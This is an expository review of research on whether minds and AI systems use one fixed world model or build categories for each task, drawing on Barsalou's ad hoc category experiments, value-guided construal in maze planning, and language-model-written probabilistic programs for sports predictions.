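# Task-specific ontologies: whether capable systems build their categories for the task or keep one fixed world model

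## One world model or many: the question and four tests

An ontology, in cognitive science and AI research, is the set of objects, categories, properties and relations that a mind or a machine uses to describe its situation. The same situation can be described with different ontologies. Movers surveying a living room sort its contents into things that go in boxes, things that need two people to lift and things that won't fit through the door. A fire officer in the same room looks for fuel, sources of ignition and ways out. An insurer separates the contents from the fixtures and picks out any item valuable enough to be listed separately in the policy. All three descriptions include the sofa, but the movers group it with the piano, the fire officer with the curtains and the insurer with the television.

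People and AI systems clearly describe their surroundings differently for different tasks, but researchers dispute why. They may draw on one master description rich enough for every task, or make a new description for each one. Psychologists study this question in people, and AI researchers study it in systems that play games, control robots or answer questions in text.

Floridi's *The Method of Levels of Abstraction* gives a similar example about wine. A taster needs variables such as bouquet, acidity and tannin. A buyer needs maker, region, vintage and price, and a cellar manager needs the serving temperature, the years in which to drink the wine and the quantity left. Floridi calls each set of variables a level of abstraction. His chess example shows that two levels can look unrelated and still describe the same thing. One observer sees only which column of the board each piece is in,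 so a rook moving up its column seems to stand still and captures seem random. Another sees only the rows. Their reports seem to describe two different games, but combining them recovers the full game. The mover's and the fire officer's descriptions of the room could likewise be partial views of one underlying description, or each could be drawn directly from the room, without any underlying description that includes both.

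### Terms

Research on the question borrows many of its terms from the theory of planning. A state is how things stand at one moment under a given description, such as the sofa being in the room and the piano in the van. An action is something an agent can do that may change the state, such as carrying the sofa out, and a plan is a sequence of actions that the agent expects to lead to a goal. The state space is the set of all the situations that a description distinguishes, so its size depends heavily on the description. If each of ten dining chairs is either in the room or in the van, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible states. A mover who does not care which chair is which needs only the number loaded, from zero to ten, which gives 11 states. Counting chairs in this way is an abstraction, a description that treats different detailed situations as the same because the difference does not matter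 for some purpose. The same abstraction would suit an insurer poorly if one of the chairs were an antique, because the insurer would need to know where that chair was.

A latent variable is a quantity that helps explain or predict observations but is not directly observed. The fire officer cannot see the wiring behind the plaster, but infers its condition from a scorched socket and a flickering lamp.

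A world model is whatever in a system lets it predict what will happen, including the results of its own actions. A mover who foresees that the sofa will stick at the turn of the stairs has one. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026) surveys more than 400 works and finds the term applied to video generators, text simulations for planning and learned models of how a robot moves. It suggests that, at its core, a world model takes the current state and an action and predicts the next state. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) defines this more precisely. If P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′, then a world model is any estimate of these probabilities whose error stays within some bound ε. For example, if a tilted sofa goes through the door nine times in ten and the mover puts the chance at 0.85, the error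 is 0.05.

An ontology lists states and actions, and a world model makes predictions about them. A mover who finds a piano heavier than expected corrects a prediction but keeps the same ontology. Richens and colleagues use a definition of a world model that takes the list of states as given. The dispute is over whether a capable system keeps one such list for all its tasks.

The remaining terms come from AI. A language model is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of a text and used for tasks such as answering questions and writing programs. Its weights are the numbers set by training. Its activations are the numbers it computes while processing an input, and they differ from one input to the next. A model learns something in context when it picks it up from the current prompt or conversation, with no change to its weights. For example, a model told that a blue sticker in this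 inventory means "goes to storage" can sort the furniture accordingly, but it can't apply that rule in a new conversation with no record of the old one.

### Three views

On the single-model view, a capable system describes everything in one lasting ontology. A mover who is also a volunteer firefighter, for example, would represent a room the same way in both jobs. In a similar hypothesis, quoted by VentureBeat, the AI researcher Yann LeCun proposes that people and animals have "only one world model engine", which they configure for the task at hand. Dawid and LeCun (2023), in *Introduction to Latent Variable Energy-Based Models*, think a machine's learned representation of the world should likewise be task-agnostic.

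The main argument for a single world model is that it saves an agent from relearning its environment for each task. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) explains that an agent that learns only from rewards has to start from scratch on each new task, whereas an agent that has learned how its environment works, apart from any goal, can reuse that knowledge. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, likewise prefers reusable knowledge of objects and physics to a separate model for every environment and task.

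LeCun's proposal is a mixed case, though. The design in Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) includes a configurator, a module that sets up the rest of the system for each task, so that perception extracts only the small part of the scene the task needs. A driver, for example, has to anticipate the other cars but can ignore the leaves on the roadside trees. One world-model engine could therefore use different ontologies for different tasks.

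That is already close to the selection view, in which the stock of concepts is fixed and each task uses only part of it. The mover knows that foam burns but leaves that out because it is irrelevant to the van. *Learning Task-Sufficient World Models by Synergizing Agentic Exploration and Structured Modeling* (2026) formalizes this idea by having the agent identify the smallest set of state variables that suffices for each task. The framework can also add variables when a task involves objects or dynamics that earlier tasks lacked, so it falls somewhere between selection and construction.

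On the construction view, a system makes new categories for a task and may not keep them afterward. Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, propose that people build small mental models as they need them. Let K be everything a person knows, τ the problem and A the answer. An ideal reasoner would compute P(A | τ, K) using all of K. That often takes too much computation, much of it wasted because little of K bears on any one problem. So the person builds a small model M from a relevant part of K and reasons inside M, on the assumption that P(A | M) is close to P(A | τ, K). They argue that a ready-made model can be used to answer questions only about the variables it contains, while people can handle considerations that nobody listed in advance, such as a star player's absence from tonight's game.

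In *Ad hoc cognition*, Casasanto and Lupyan (2011) go much further. They suggest that people may construct every concept afresh each time they use it, and that the apparent stability of concepts may be an illusion. This would apply to "chair" as much as to "two-person lift". The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes this proposal from ad hoc categories in the narrower sense, which are groupings that people put together for a particular goal.

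The three views lead to different expectations. If the single-model view is right, whatever a system learns about the room on one job should be available on the next, and the mover with fire training should be able to say, halfway through loading the van, which way the smoke would go. If the selection view is right, the system should use different categories for different tasks, but it should have had all of them beforehand, and each should return unchanged when another task calls for it. If the construction view is right, the system should form categories it didn't have before, show some effort or delay when it begins an unfamiliar kind of job, and possibly produce descriptions from two jobs that can't be combined into one.

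### Old features in new groupings

Selecting a category is harder to distinguish from constructing one than these predictions suggest, because a new category can consist entirely of old features. A mover who has known about weight and width since childhood may have first combined them this morning into the category "too heavy for one person and too wide for the door."

Five yes-or-no features distinguish 2⁵, or 32, kinds of object. Any set of those kinds could serve as a category, so there are 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible categories. Nobody has that many ready for use. A defender of the selection view can say that they were all there from the start, but finding the helpful one among them is most of the work that the construction view describes.

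The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science entry on concepts describes a related worry among philosophers, that learning could never let a thinker express anything new if it only rearranged concepts the thinker already had. Some philosophers have replied by showing how a mind could introduce a representation with new content, and psychologists have a detailed account of children doing something like this when they learn the natural numbers. So there are at least two degrees of novelty, a new grouping of old features and a new feature. A reasonable working rule is to count a category as constructed if nothing in the system grouped its members together before the task, and to say separately whether the features were also new.

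A task may also change which information a thinker uses about a category, rather than the category itself. The same entry points out that a bird hunter and a pet bird's owner can share the concept "bird" while drawing on different knowledge about it. *Concepts* (2010) treats the choice between stored and created concepts as a false dilemma, since a stable core can produce representations that suit the context on demand. Hernández-Conde similarly distinguishes a stored concept from the same concept in use. This seems right for everyday words like "bird", but it is less clear what the stable core would be for a grouping that nobody has made before.

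An experiment's design can also determine its answer. In *What Is Worth Representing?*, Dai, Gopnik and colleagues (2026) distinguish the world, the model an agent builds for one task, and a lasting library of parts it carries between tasks. In one of their experiments, 70 people worked out causal rules among flasks that had a temperature, a colour and a weight. At each step they chose whether to see the results at a coarse, medium or fine grain; finer results distinguished more values but were noisier. They chose medium on 43% of decisions, fine on 38% and coarse on 19%, and the share of medium rose from 35% to 46% over the tasks. Medium was also the grain that sufficed for the goals, so people did seem to choose a description that suited the task. But they could choose only among the three grains provided, so the experiment could not have shown anyone creating a new one.

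In another experiment, a language model has to invent the vocabulary for a planning program, including its predicates (properties or relations that can be true or false) and the actions it can plan with. This is closer to building categories for the task, but the language model may already have had the concept behind a predicate that is new to the library.

### Four tests

Four questions help classify a particular case. The first is whether the system creates new categories or picks them from an existing stock. Answering this requires examining the system before the task, and that examination is seldom complete for a person with a lifetime of experience or a large language model trained on an internet's worth of material.

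One test is whether the categories outlast the task. They may vanish when the job ends, survive in a notebook or a file, or become part of how the system describes every later room. Neither persistence nor disappearance is enough to show whether the system built the categories for the task. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that people who pursue the same goal often enough come to keep the categories they first made for it, so a lasting category may still have been built for a task. A category that disappears may still be stored in a fixed world model, where the system can use it again.

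One test is whether a system's behaviour depends on its categories. A mover may claim to sort boxes by weight but in fact load them by size. We could find out by putting a "light" label on a heavy box and seeing whether the mover puts it somewhere else in the van. With a neural network, researchers can alter the activations that seem to carry a category and see whether the output changes. Without such a test, researchers may find a category in a system that has no effect on its behaviour.

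Can an outsider recover the system's categories and translate them? Recovering them means working out which situations the system treats alike, and translating them means putting those groupings into the outsider's own terms. Success at one does not guarantee success at the other. For example, an apprentice may learn which chalk mark goes on which box, and so predict the order of loading, without learning what the marks mean. Richens and colleagues study what an observer can recover from an agent's choices alone, but in their setup the observer and the agent share a list of states from the start, so the problem of translation does not arise.

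The answers matter for AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue what people intend, because methods that read a model's concepts, or tie a goal to one of them, usually assume that the concept stays the same. Suppose engineers find the activation pattern for "person" in a household robot and build a safety rule on it. If the robot, told to clear the floor quickly, represents the room only as obstacles and free space, the rule depends on a concept the robot is no longer using. The same assumption matters for ontology identification, the problem of finding which parts of a system's internal model correspond to the things people care about. It can also be built into the tools. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, examined sparse autoencoders, programs that break a model's activations down into many candidate concepts, only a few of them active at once. The standard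 training method treats the concepts at each point in a text as independent of those at every other point, and assumes that about the same number is needed throughout. In the two language models they measured, the activations grew more complex as the text went on, and the preceding 500 tokens (words or pieces of words) accounted for up to 80% of the variation at a given point. These results conflict with the tool's assumptions, although such changes along a text need not involve any change of ontology.

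## Ad hoc categories: Barsalou's experiments on grouping things for a goal

Much of the experimental case for the construction view goes back to the psychologist Lawrence Barsalou. In *Ad hoc categories*, Barsalou (1983) studied groupings such as "things to take from one's home during a fire", whose members include children, a dog, a stereo and a blanket. He defined an ad hoc category as one that cuts across the way properties cluster in the world and that most people rarely think of.

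Barsalou compared ad hoc categories, such as things to save from a burning house, with what he called common categories, such as birds, fruit and furniture. Animals with feathers usually fly and build nests, and they rarely have gills. Because these properties go together, people notice birds as a group without any particular aim in mind. The things to save from a fire have no such cluster of shared properties. A dog has far more in common with wolves and rabbits, which are outside the category, than with a stereo, which is in it.

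### A model of similarity and memory

In the 1970s, psychologists found that common categories have a typicality gradient, an ordering from good examples to poor ones. People consider a chair a better example of furniture than a bookcase, and they aren't sure whether a radio counts at all. Barsalou expected ad hoc categories to have a gradient too, based on a two-part model, although people could have treated them as plain lists of equally good examples.

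One part compares an item with the category. It follows the psychologist Amos Tversky's account of similarity, in which shared properties make two things more alike and unshared properties make them less alike. If A is the set of an item's properties and B the set that makes up the category concept, then

similarity = θ f(A ∩ B) − α f(A − B) − β f(B − A)

where f measures how much a set of properties matters, and θ, α and β are weights. Suppose the fire category has just two properties, irreplaceable and easy to carry. Let f count properties, set θ and β to 1, and set α to 0 so that an item's other properties make no difference. A photo album has both properties and scores 2. A grandmother's piano is irreplaceable but too heavy to carry, so it scores 1 − 1 = 0, and a refrigerator scores −2.

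The other part is a network of associations, which grow stronger with frequent and recent use. The word "furniture" brings a chair to mind, "oak" and "maple" bring up "tree", and the properties in the concept "bird" bring up one another. An ad hoc category should lack all these links, because people have rarely used it.

The model therefore predicts that people will judge how typical an item is as consistently for ad hoc categories as for common ones, because this judgment requires only a comparison of properties. It also predicts that people will be worse at listing the members of ad hoc categories than those of common ones, remembering them, or recognizing the category from them.

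### Judging and listing members

In Experiment 1, 12 undergraduates read eight short stories about people with goals. A category name and six items followed each story. In one story, Roy has double-crossed the Mafia in Las Vegas and needs a way to avoid being killed. The students circled the items that belonged to the category and ranked all six from best example to worst. Agreement among their rankings averaged .87, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete).

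The .87 figure is partly due to easy comparisons, such as hiding in the mountains of South America versus staying at home in Las Vegas. Agreement was .54 among the clear members alone and .37 among the clear non-members. So the students did share an ordering within the category, though they agreed on it less than .87 suggests.

Experiments 2a and 2b compared nine ad hoc categories, such as things that can float, with nine common ones. In 2a, 20 students wrote down the first four examples of each category that came to mind. The 80 answers per category included an average of 20.33 different answers for common categories and 37.00 for ad hoc ones. The most popular answer came from 84% of students for a common category and 56% for an ad hoc one.

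This could mean only that the ad hoc categories were bigger. Barsalou replied that category size would not explain why answers for common categories concentrated on a few examples. On average, each common category had 1.21 examples that at least 16 of the 20 students listed, and the ad hoc categories had none. His reply is somewhat persuasive, but he did not match the categories for size, so the listing task is weaker evidence about memory than the recall experiment that followed.

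In Experiment 2b, Barsalou took six examples from each category, ranging from the most often named to the least, and asked new students how typical they were. Twelve students rated the examples, with agreement of .56 for ad hoc categories and .50 for common ones. Another 12 ranked them, with agreement of .54 for ad hoc categories and .57 for common ones. Neither difference was statistically significant. People had named quite different members for the ad hoc categories, but students who were given the members ordered them about as consistently as they ordered birds or tools.

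### Remembering members and recognizing the category

In Experiment 3, 36 students each studied 48 words in 12 groups of four. A third saw words from common categories, such as potato, corn, celery and spinach under the label "vegetables". Another third saw words from ad hoc categories, such as telephone, helicopter, camera and refrigerator under "manufactured by humans". The rest saw unrelated words, such as grease, spider, admiral and copper, under a row of Xs. The words in the three lists were about equally frequent in English and equally easy to picture. The students then wrote down the words they could remember.

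| Free recall, average per student | Common | Ad hoc | Unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the 48 words recalled | 58% | 42% | 33% |
| Groups with at least one word recalled (of 12) | 9.42 | 7.33 | 7.33 |
| Words recalled from each such group (of 4) | 2.94 | 2.72 | 2.15 |
| Words recalled that were not on the list | 2.42 | 0.92 | 1.08 |

Students were no better at remembering an ad hoc category than a set of four unrelated words. When they did remember one, though, it helped them recall more of its words. Barsalou then gave the labels to the two groups that had seen them and asked for the words again. Recall rose to 73% for common categories and 59% for ad hoc ones, so students had more trouble recalling the members of ad hoc categories even when they were given the names. The errors fit this explanation too. A strong link from "vegetables" to its members will sometimes lead a student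 to recall "carrot" when it wasn't on the list, and students with the common list made more than twice as many such mistakes.

Experiment 4 reversed the task. Twenty-four students saw sets of four items and tried to name what the items in each set had in common. One set was moving to a remote part of Wyoming, sailing around the world, going to Mexico, and becoming a drunk in Detroit. Before seeing each set, half the students read a story that made the goal clear without naming the category. For this set, it was the story about Roy.

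Students rated the ease of finding an ad hoc category at 6.33 out of 7 when they had read a story and 4.29 when they had not. For common categories, the rating was close to 7 either way. Students' answers were also more alike with a story: judges who sorted the 12 labels for each ad hoc set found slightly more than two different ideas among them, compared with almost six without a story. This matters for whether an outsider can recover a system's categories, because even a person who knows all the same objects may not see what a grouping is for without knowing the goal.

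Together, the experiments make it likely that people work out the typicality gradient of an ad hoc category on the spot. A stored gradient would need stored links between the category and its members, and those links looked weak or absent in both the listing and recall tasks.

### Ideals and averages

The comparison model does not specify which properties go into the category concept. For common categories, a good first approximation is the average of the members' properties. A dog is a more typical mammal than a dolphin because it shares more with other mammals, which psychologists call family resemblance. In 1985, Barsalou reported that family resemblance does not explain typicality in goal-derived categories, his term for all categories, new or familiar, that serve a goal and cut across natural clusters.

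Barsalou (2026) explains in *Ad Hoc Categories* that how typical a member of these categories is depends on its closeness to an ideal, the feature that would serve the goal best. For foods to eat on a diet, the ideal is zero calories. Hardly any food has zero calories, so the best example can be far from the average one. Family resemblance did not predict typicality, but members that people had often encountered in that role seemed more typical.

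Ideals also affect typicality in ordinary categories. Vegetables seem more typical the more nutritious they are, in addition to the effect of family resemblance. Dieciuc and Folstein (2018), in *Typicality*, review similar results among experts. Menominee fishermen in Wisconsin rated sturgeon and trout as the most typical fish, while their European American neighbours chose game fish. Each group chose the fish it valued most. Tree experts rated less weedy trees as more typical. A lasting category can therefore still reflect what people use it for, which makes it harder to treat such categories as a neutral description of the world.

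### How a category forms and then settles

Barsalou later described in more detail how people construct ad hoc categories. A person planning a holiday starts from a frame, a familiar outline of a trip with slots for the destination, transport and luggage. They then narrow a slot with constraints and preferences. Someone in Glasgow might want a destination reachable by train with as few stops as possible, and the resulting category would contain Inverness, London, Brussels and Paris.

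People may have to find the members of an ad hoc category by generating candidates and testing them. In his 1983 paper, Barsalou gave the example of restaurants where one can watch a sunset. Nobody has a list of these in memory, but a person can go through the local Indian and seafood restaurants and check each for large windows, a western exposure and a clear view.

With repetition the search becomes unnecessary, because direct links form between the category and its members. Barsalou and Brian Ross tested this by showing people lists of words and then asking, without warning, how many came from each category. People are good at this with common categories, apparently because each word automatically brings its category to mind. At first they couldn't do it with ad hoc categories, but after a week of working with those categories, they did as well as with common ones.

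Frequent use can also establish a goal-derived category across a whole culture. Barsalou suggests that "food" is one such category, because it includes some plants, animals and manufactured things but not others. People use it so often that it has its own word, and the same is true of "buyer" and "payment". If he is right, some categories that seem to belong to a fixed ontology began as task-specific ones and were kept because they were useful.

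### The claim that all concepts are ad hoc

Casasanto and Lupyan extend the idea to every concept. They argue that even the concepts that seem most stable come from the same processes as the obviously improvised ones, and that a concept's content depends on the physical, social and linguistic setting and on the person's past experience. Athanasopoulos, Flecken and Vanek (2026) use this proposal in *Ad hoc concepts and linguistic relativity* to reinterpret research on how the language people speak affects their thinking.

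Some of the best evidence that categories change with context concerns everyday categories. In one study that Dieciuc and Folstein describe, people ranked drinks for a mid-morning break as coffee, tea, milk, but for a truck stop that sold donuts they put milk ahead of tea. In another, Yeh and Barsalou asked people to judge how typical items were of their categories, without giving a context. Two people's judgments correlated at only .45, and one person's judgments two weeks apart at .81. When the researchers specified a situation, the correlations rose to .70 and .88. People who listed a category's features twice, two weeks apart, repeated only 67% of them.

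Defenders of stable concepts can accept nearly all of this. The philosopher Machery defines a concept as information a person keeps in long-term memory and uses by default, which lets the person also use other information when the situation requires it. Dieciuc and Folstein make a related distinction between structural typicality, which reflects how long-term memory stores correlations among features, and functional typicality, which depends on which part of that knowledge a task activates.

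Their most persuasive evidence comes from semantic dementia, a disease that gradually destroys knowledge of what things are. Patients forget the unusual members of a category before the typical ones. They may deny that a penguin is a bird but accept that a butterfly is one, and when drawing from memory, they may leave the horn off a rhino or give a duck four legs. These mistakes are much easier to explain if the disease gradually damages a lasting store of knowledge in which similar things are kept close together than if concepts exist only at the moment of use.

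Casasanto and Lupyan accept that past experience shapes each new concept, so they also need something that lasts. The disagreement is partly about whether that lasting material counts as a concept. Hernández-Conde says in *Articulating Context-Dependence* that the main weakness of Casasanto and Lupyan's proposal is that they do not place it within a worked-out theory. For ordinary words, the stable-core reply seems stronger, since a correlation of .81 after two weeks is fairly stable.

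### Construction or selection

The students in these experiments already knew what telephones and helicopters were and that some things float, so the experiments provide no evidence about new features. They are fairly good evidence that the groupings were new, since students found the ad hoc groups no easier to retrieve than random ones.

A defender of the selection view could still object that a recall test can't easily distinguish a very weak link from a missing one, since links in Barsalou's model can have any strength. Barsalou also chose the ad hoc categories by intuition, as ones that people seldom use, without checking whether his students had thought about them before.

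The choice of categories is a more serious problem. The recall experiment used single words, so it left out richer categories such as ways to escape the Mafia, where each item takes a phrase to describe. Most of the remaining categories, such as "can float", "has a smell" and "is a liquid", rest on one familiar property. A student who thinks of things that float may only be picking a known property and looking for things that have it. Working out how Roy might escape the Mafia is a much better example of constructing a category, but there is no recall data for it.

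The students also never had to form a category from a goal alone. Barsalou gave them the category's name in the first three experiments and its members in the fourth. He thought that predicting which properties a goal will make relevant was perhaps among the hardest problems in the area, and he expected the answer to come from a theory of problem solving.

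## How people simplify a problem before solving it: mazes and sports predictions

Barsalou left open how a goal determines which properties of things matter. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2022), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, propose an answer for planning problems. Most earlier theories assumed that a planner starts with a complete description of the problem and saves effort during the search, for example by looking only a few chess moves ahead. Ho and colleagues suggest that people also save effort before the search, by leaving things out of the description. They call the simplified description a construal and their theory value-guided construal.

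### Two loops and a formula

The theory consists of two nested loops. The outer loop chooses a construal, and the inner loop finds the best plan for someone who believes that construal. A plan can look good in a construal and still fail in the world. In one of their examples, a person in a living room remembers that the coffee table will move when pulled but forgets about the couch, and so stumbles over it while pulling the table. The theory therefore judges a construal by how well its plan works in the real task:

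VOR(c) = U(π_c) − C(c)

VOR stands for value of representation. The symbol c is a construal, π_c is the best plan under that construal, U(π_c) is how well the plan does in the real task, and C(c) is the mental effort the construal requires. Ho and colleagues set C(c) to the number of cause-and-effect relationships the construal includes. In their maze experiments, each obstacle is one such relationship, because a person who tries to move into its space stays put.

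Most of the mazes had seven obstacles. A construal can include or omit each one, so there are 2⁷, or 128, possible construals. Each step to the goal adds a penalty of 1, and so does each obstacle in the construal. Suppose the left-hand route would take 10 steps, but obstacle A blocks it completely. Obstacle B is on the right-hand route, and going around it lengthens that route from 14 steps to 16. The other five obstacles are in corners away from both routes.

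A plan that ignores an obstacle may push against it forever. The model shrinks the cost of each later step by 1%, so being stuck forever costs 100 and not an infinite amount. (The same discount would take about one step off the 16-step route, which the table ignores.)

| Obstacles in the construal | What the plan does in the real maze | U | C | VOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Goes left and gets stuck at A | −100 | 0 | −100 |
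| A | Goes right and gets stuck at B | −100 | 1 | −101 |
| A and B | Goes right and around B | −16 | 2 | −18 |
| All seven | Goes right and around B | −16 | 7 | −23 |

The best construal contains A and B. It leads to the same route as the complete description but takes five points less effort to keep in mind. Obstacle A belongs in it even though the planner never goes near it, because A is the reason for going right. A good construal can be hard to find. In this example, adding A alone makes things slightly worse, so a planner who added one obstacle at a time and kept only those that helped immediately would never reach the best pair.

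The model turns these values into predictions about each obstacle. It assigns each construal a probability proportional to exp(VOR/0.1), so a one-point advantage in VOR makes a construal about 22,000 times as likely. The predicted chance that a person has an obstacle in mind is the total probability of all the construals that contain it. In the example, this chance is almost 1 for A and B and almost 0 for the rest. The chance can be intermediate when several construals are about equally good.

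Ho and colleagues computed the value of every construal for every maze to set a standard of ideal simplification against which to compare people. They don't suggest that people compute these values, and they leave open how people find their construals.

### What people noticed and remembered

In the first experiment, people used arrow keys to move a dot through 12 mazes on an 11-by-11 grid. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of each obstacle on an eight-point scale. The 161 people in the analysis reported being more aware of obstacles that the model included. On a 0-to-1 scale, awareness was 0.13 higher for each one-standard-deviation increase in the model's prediction. The relationship was similar in a second group of 162 people, who had to plan the whole route in advance because the obstacles disappeared when they made their first move.

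People may not be good at reporting what they were aware of a moment ago. Ho and colleagues therefore designed four "critical" mazes with obstacles like A in the example, which matter to the plan but are far from the best route. Of the 156 people who solved them, half then saw two possible positions for an obstacle and chose the one where they thought it had been. The model predicted their accuracy and confidence.

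People might remember some obstacles better because of how the maze looks or because they passed close to them. To check this, the researchers gave two control groups the recall test. The 88 people in one group saw the same patterns for as long as the original participants had, but only watched for a red dot. The 80 people in the other group followed a trail of "breadcrumbs" along an earlier participant's route, so they made the same moves without planning them. The model still helped predict the planners' memory after the researchers accounted for both groups' answers.

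In two more experiments, with 167 and 179 people, the obstacles were hidden. Before setting off, people could uncover them one at a time by moving the mouse over them. They were more likely to uncover obstacles that the model included, and they looked at those obstacles for longer. These mouse movements are the study's most direct record of planning. But people couldn't know an obstacle was important before they had found it, so they must have worked out at least part of the construal while uncovering the obstacles.

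Ho and colleagues also compared the model with ten other predictors. Two were search algorithms, which would make people notice obstacles as a by-product of trying out routes. Two came from theories of how people represent places by what they lead to, and the rest were distances, such as from an obstacle to the goal or to the route taken. They put all the predictors into one statistical model, removed them one at a time, and used AIC, a score that balances accuracy against the number of predictors, to measure how much the fit worsened. A larger rise in AIC means the removed predictor contributed more.

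| Measure | Rise in AIC without value-guided construal | Largest rise for a rival |
|---|---|---|
| Awareness, initial mazes | 499 | 1,080 (distance from route taken) |
| Awareness after two steps, obstacles hidden once moving | 204 | 244 (distance from best route) |
| Awareness, critical mazes | 484 | 72 (distance from route taken) |
| Recall accuracy, critical mazes | 112 | 6 (distance from route taken) |
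| Uncovering obstacles, initial mazes | 292 | 163 (distance from best route) |

Value-guided construal came first or second on every measure, including those not in the table. In the initial mazes, distance from the route predicted awareness better than the model did. Relevant obstacles are usually near the route, so those mazes don't separate the two explanations well. In the critical mazes, which were designed to separate them, the model did much better than distance. This is good evidence that people keep track of what matters to a plan, but it doesn't show that they do so "optimally", the word Ho and colleagues use.

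### The effect of attention

A later study, *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning*, found that people depart systematically from the ideal. Da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues reanalysed the first two maze experiments and ran a new one with 35 people in a laboratory. Participants had six seconds to study each maze while looking at its centre, and an eye tracker checked that they did. Differences in their awareness of obstacles were therefore unlikely to come from looking directly at some and not others.

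People who were aware of one obstacle tended to be aware of its two nearest neighbours too, and less aware of the obstacles farthest from it, even after the researchers accounted for what value-guided construal predicted. Their awareness also matched the ideal construal more closely when the relevant obstacles were mostly on the left or right, which fits how people direct attention to one side of what they see.

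da Silva Castanheira and colleagues added this effect to the model as a "spotlight" of attention. They replaced the prediction for each obstacle with a weighted average of its own prediction and those of any obstacles within three squares. An irrelevant obstacle beside two relevant ones then becomes more likely to enter the construal, and a relevant one among irrelevant ones becomes less likely to. The new model fitted people's reports better in all three sets of data. In the laboratory data, though, the improvement came only from mazes with relevant obstacles on both sides. In the others the original model fitted better.

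A reviewer objected that the study relied on people's own reports of awareness and had not shown that these affected how well they planned. The researchers replied that, in the data from Ho and colleagues, average awareness of an obstacle correlated at .86 with how accurately people recalled it and at .76 with how often they uncovered it. They also found, unexpectedly, that people solved mazes faster on trials where their awareness departed further from the ideal construal. da Silva Castanheira and colleagues think this may be because grouping obstacles by side makes people faster but moves their awareness away from the ideal. If so, the formula leaves out the effort of selecting scattered obstacles, which matters to people. Performance was also close to perfect, so a better construal could not have improved it much.

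The attention study doesn't explain how people form a construal step by step. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (2026) proposes that people build it as they plan, rather than choosing it beforehand. They start to imagine a path, scan the area just ahead for objects likely to matter, add those to the construal and continue. The paper tests this idea on the maze task and on a task in which people predict how a ball will fall through obstacles, and concludes that people alternate between simulating and adding objects. This fits the mouse experiments well, since those participants had to discover the obstacles while planning.

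### Probabilistic programs

In the maze task, everything a person could include in a construal is already on the screen. Wong and colleagues study problems that don't come with a fixed set of things to consider, such as predicting who will win a canoe race. They think people build a small model for each situation. They call a system that does this a Model Synthesis Architecture, and they built one in which a language model writes a probabilistic program for each story.

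A probabilistic program is a computer program that makes some of its choices at random, so each run produces one way things might have happened. It can learn from evidence by running many times and discarding the runs that contradict what is known. The remaining runs show how likely each explanation is.

Suppose Kay and Avery compete at tug-of-war, and a program gives each of them a strength of 8 or 6 with equal probability. In any match, each has a one-in-four chance of making half an effort, which halves their pull. The harder pull wins, and equal pulls are a draw. In 64 typical runs, Kay wins about 22 times, and Kay's strength is 8 in 16 of those. Given that Kay won, the program's estimate of the chance that Kay's strength is 8 therefore rises from 50% to 16/22, or 73%. Avery is also more likely to have a strength of 6 or to have made half an effort.

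The same runs can predict a rematch. Strength stays the same and effort varies, so the program gives Kay a 56% chance of winning again. Now suppose Kay hurt a shoulder in the first match, and the program cuts an injured athlete's pull by 30%. Kay's chance falls to 19%, because Kay can now win only by pulling with full effort while Avery pulls with half effort. The program needs just one more variable to account for the injury, and it still uses the result of the first match to estimate both athletes' strength.

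### From a story to a prediction

One story in the study by Wong and colleagues includes this injury. Their system turns the story into a prediction in five steps, using the language model Llama 3.1 70B for the first four.

1. The language model translates the results and the questions into lines of code. One line records that Kay pulled a shoulder muscle in match 1, using a name for the injury that the program doesn't yet define.
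2. It then writes a plain-English account of what else might matter. In this case it wrote that strength varies between athletes, that stronger athletes probably try harder, and that a pulled muscle is rare and weakens an athlete in later matches. It writes eight such accounts, and the system keeps the one that scores best when the language model evaluates them.
3. With each account it lists which variables depend on which others. For example, an athlete's pull depends on strength, effort and earlier injuries.
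4. It turns the account into a program. In the published example, an athlete has a 5% chance of pulling a muscle in any match and then loses 30% of pulling strength.
5. The system runs the program, discards runs that contradict the results in the story, and answers the questions from the rest.

*Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought* (2026) notes that the language model in this design supplies general knowledge and writes the program, while the prediction of the winner comes from running that program.

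### The Model Olympics

Wong and colleagues tested the system on the Model Olympics, a set of short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon. Each story describes the results of several contests and comes with eight questions, such as how strong an athlete is, how much effort the athlete made in one race and who would win a new one. People answered each question with five clicks on a scale, which let them show how unsure they were. If they thought an athlete was either very strong or very weak, for example, they could click at both ends.

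Each of the three experiments left more for the reader to fill in than the one before. In the first, 78 people read 6 of the 18 stories each, with a full explanation of how strength, effort or accuracy affects the result. In the second, 80 people read the same stories with only a brief mention of those factors. In the third, 20 people acted as sports commentators and added details that would change their own predictions, such as a stomach virus or an energy drink. Another 20 people then judged nine stories with these details.

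The researchers compared the system with three alternatives. The first was a set of programs they had written by hand for each sport. These programs had no variables for viruses or energy drinks, so the researchers could use them only in the first two experiments. The other two alternatives used Llama alone, either answering directly or reasoning in words first. The researchers regarded the version that reasoned first as an ablation, a version of the system with a part removed, because it never runs a program.

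For comparison, the researchers repeatedly split the participants into two random halves and measured how well the halves agreed. The system's average answers generally matched people's about as well as one half matched the other. The spread of its answers was also about as close to people's as the halves were to each other. People's answers tended to resemble those of the synthesized and handwritten programs more than those of Llama alone. The gap between the system and Llama alone was small for biathlon, larger for canoe racing and largest in the third experiment.

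Llama on its own often gave too much weight to a surprising result. In one story, athlete A's teams beat athlete C's in every race but one. People judged C to be fairly weak, but Llama rated C as strong and said C would probably win next time. A program is less likely to make this mistake, because it has to fit all the results at once and can attribute the odd one to a lack of effort.

The comparison is somewhat uneven, however, because the system wrote each program with complete example programs for other sports, while Llama alone had only the instructions and the story. The model dates from 2024, and Wong and colleagues expected newer reasoning models to answer the questions better and write better programs. Their result is therefore weak evidence of how today's language models would do without a program.

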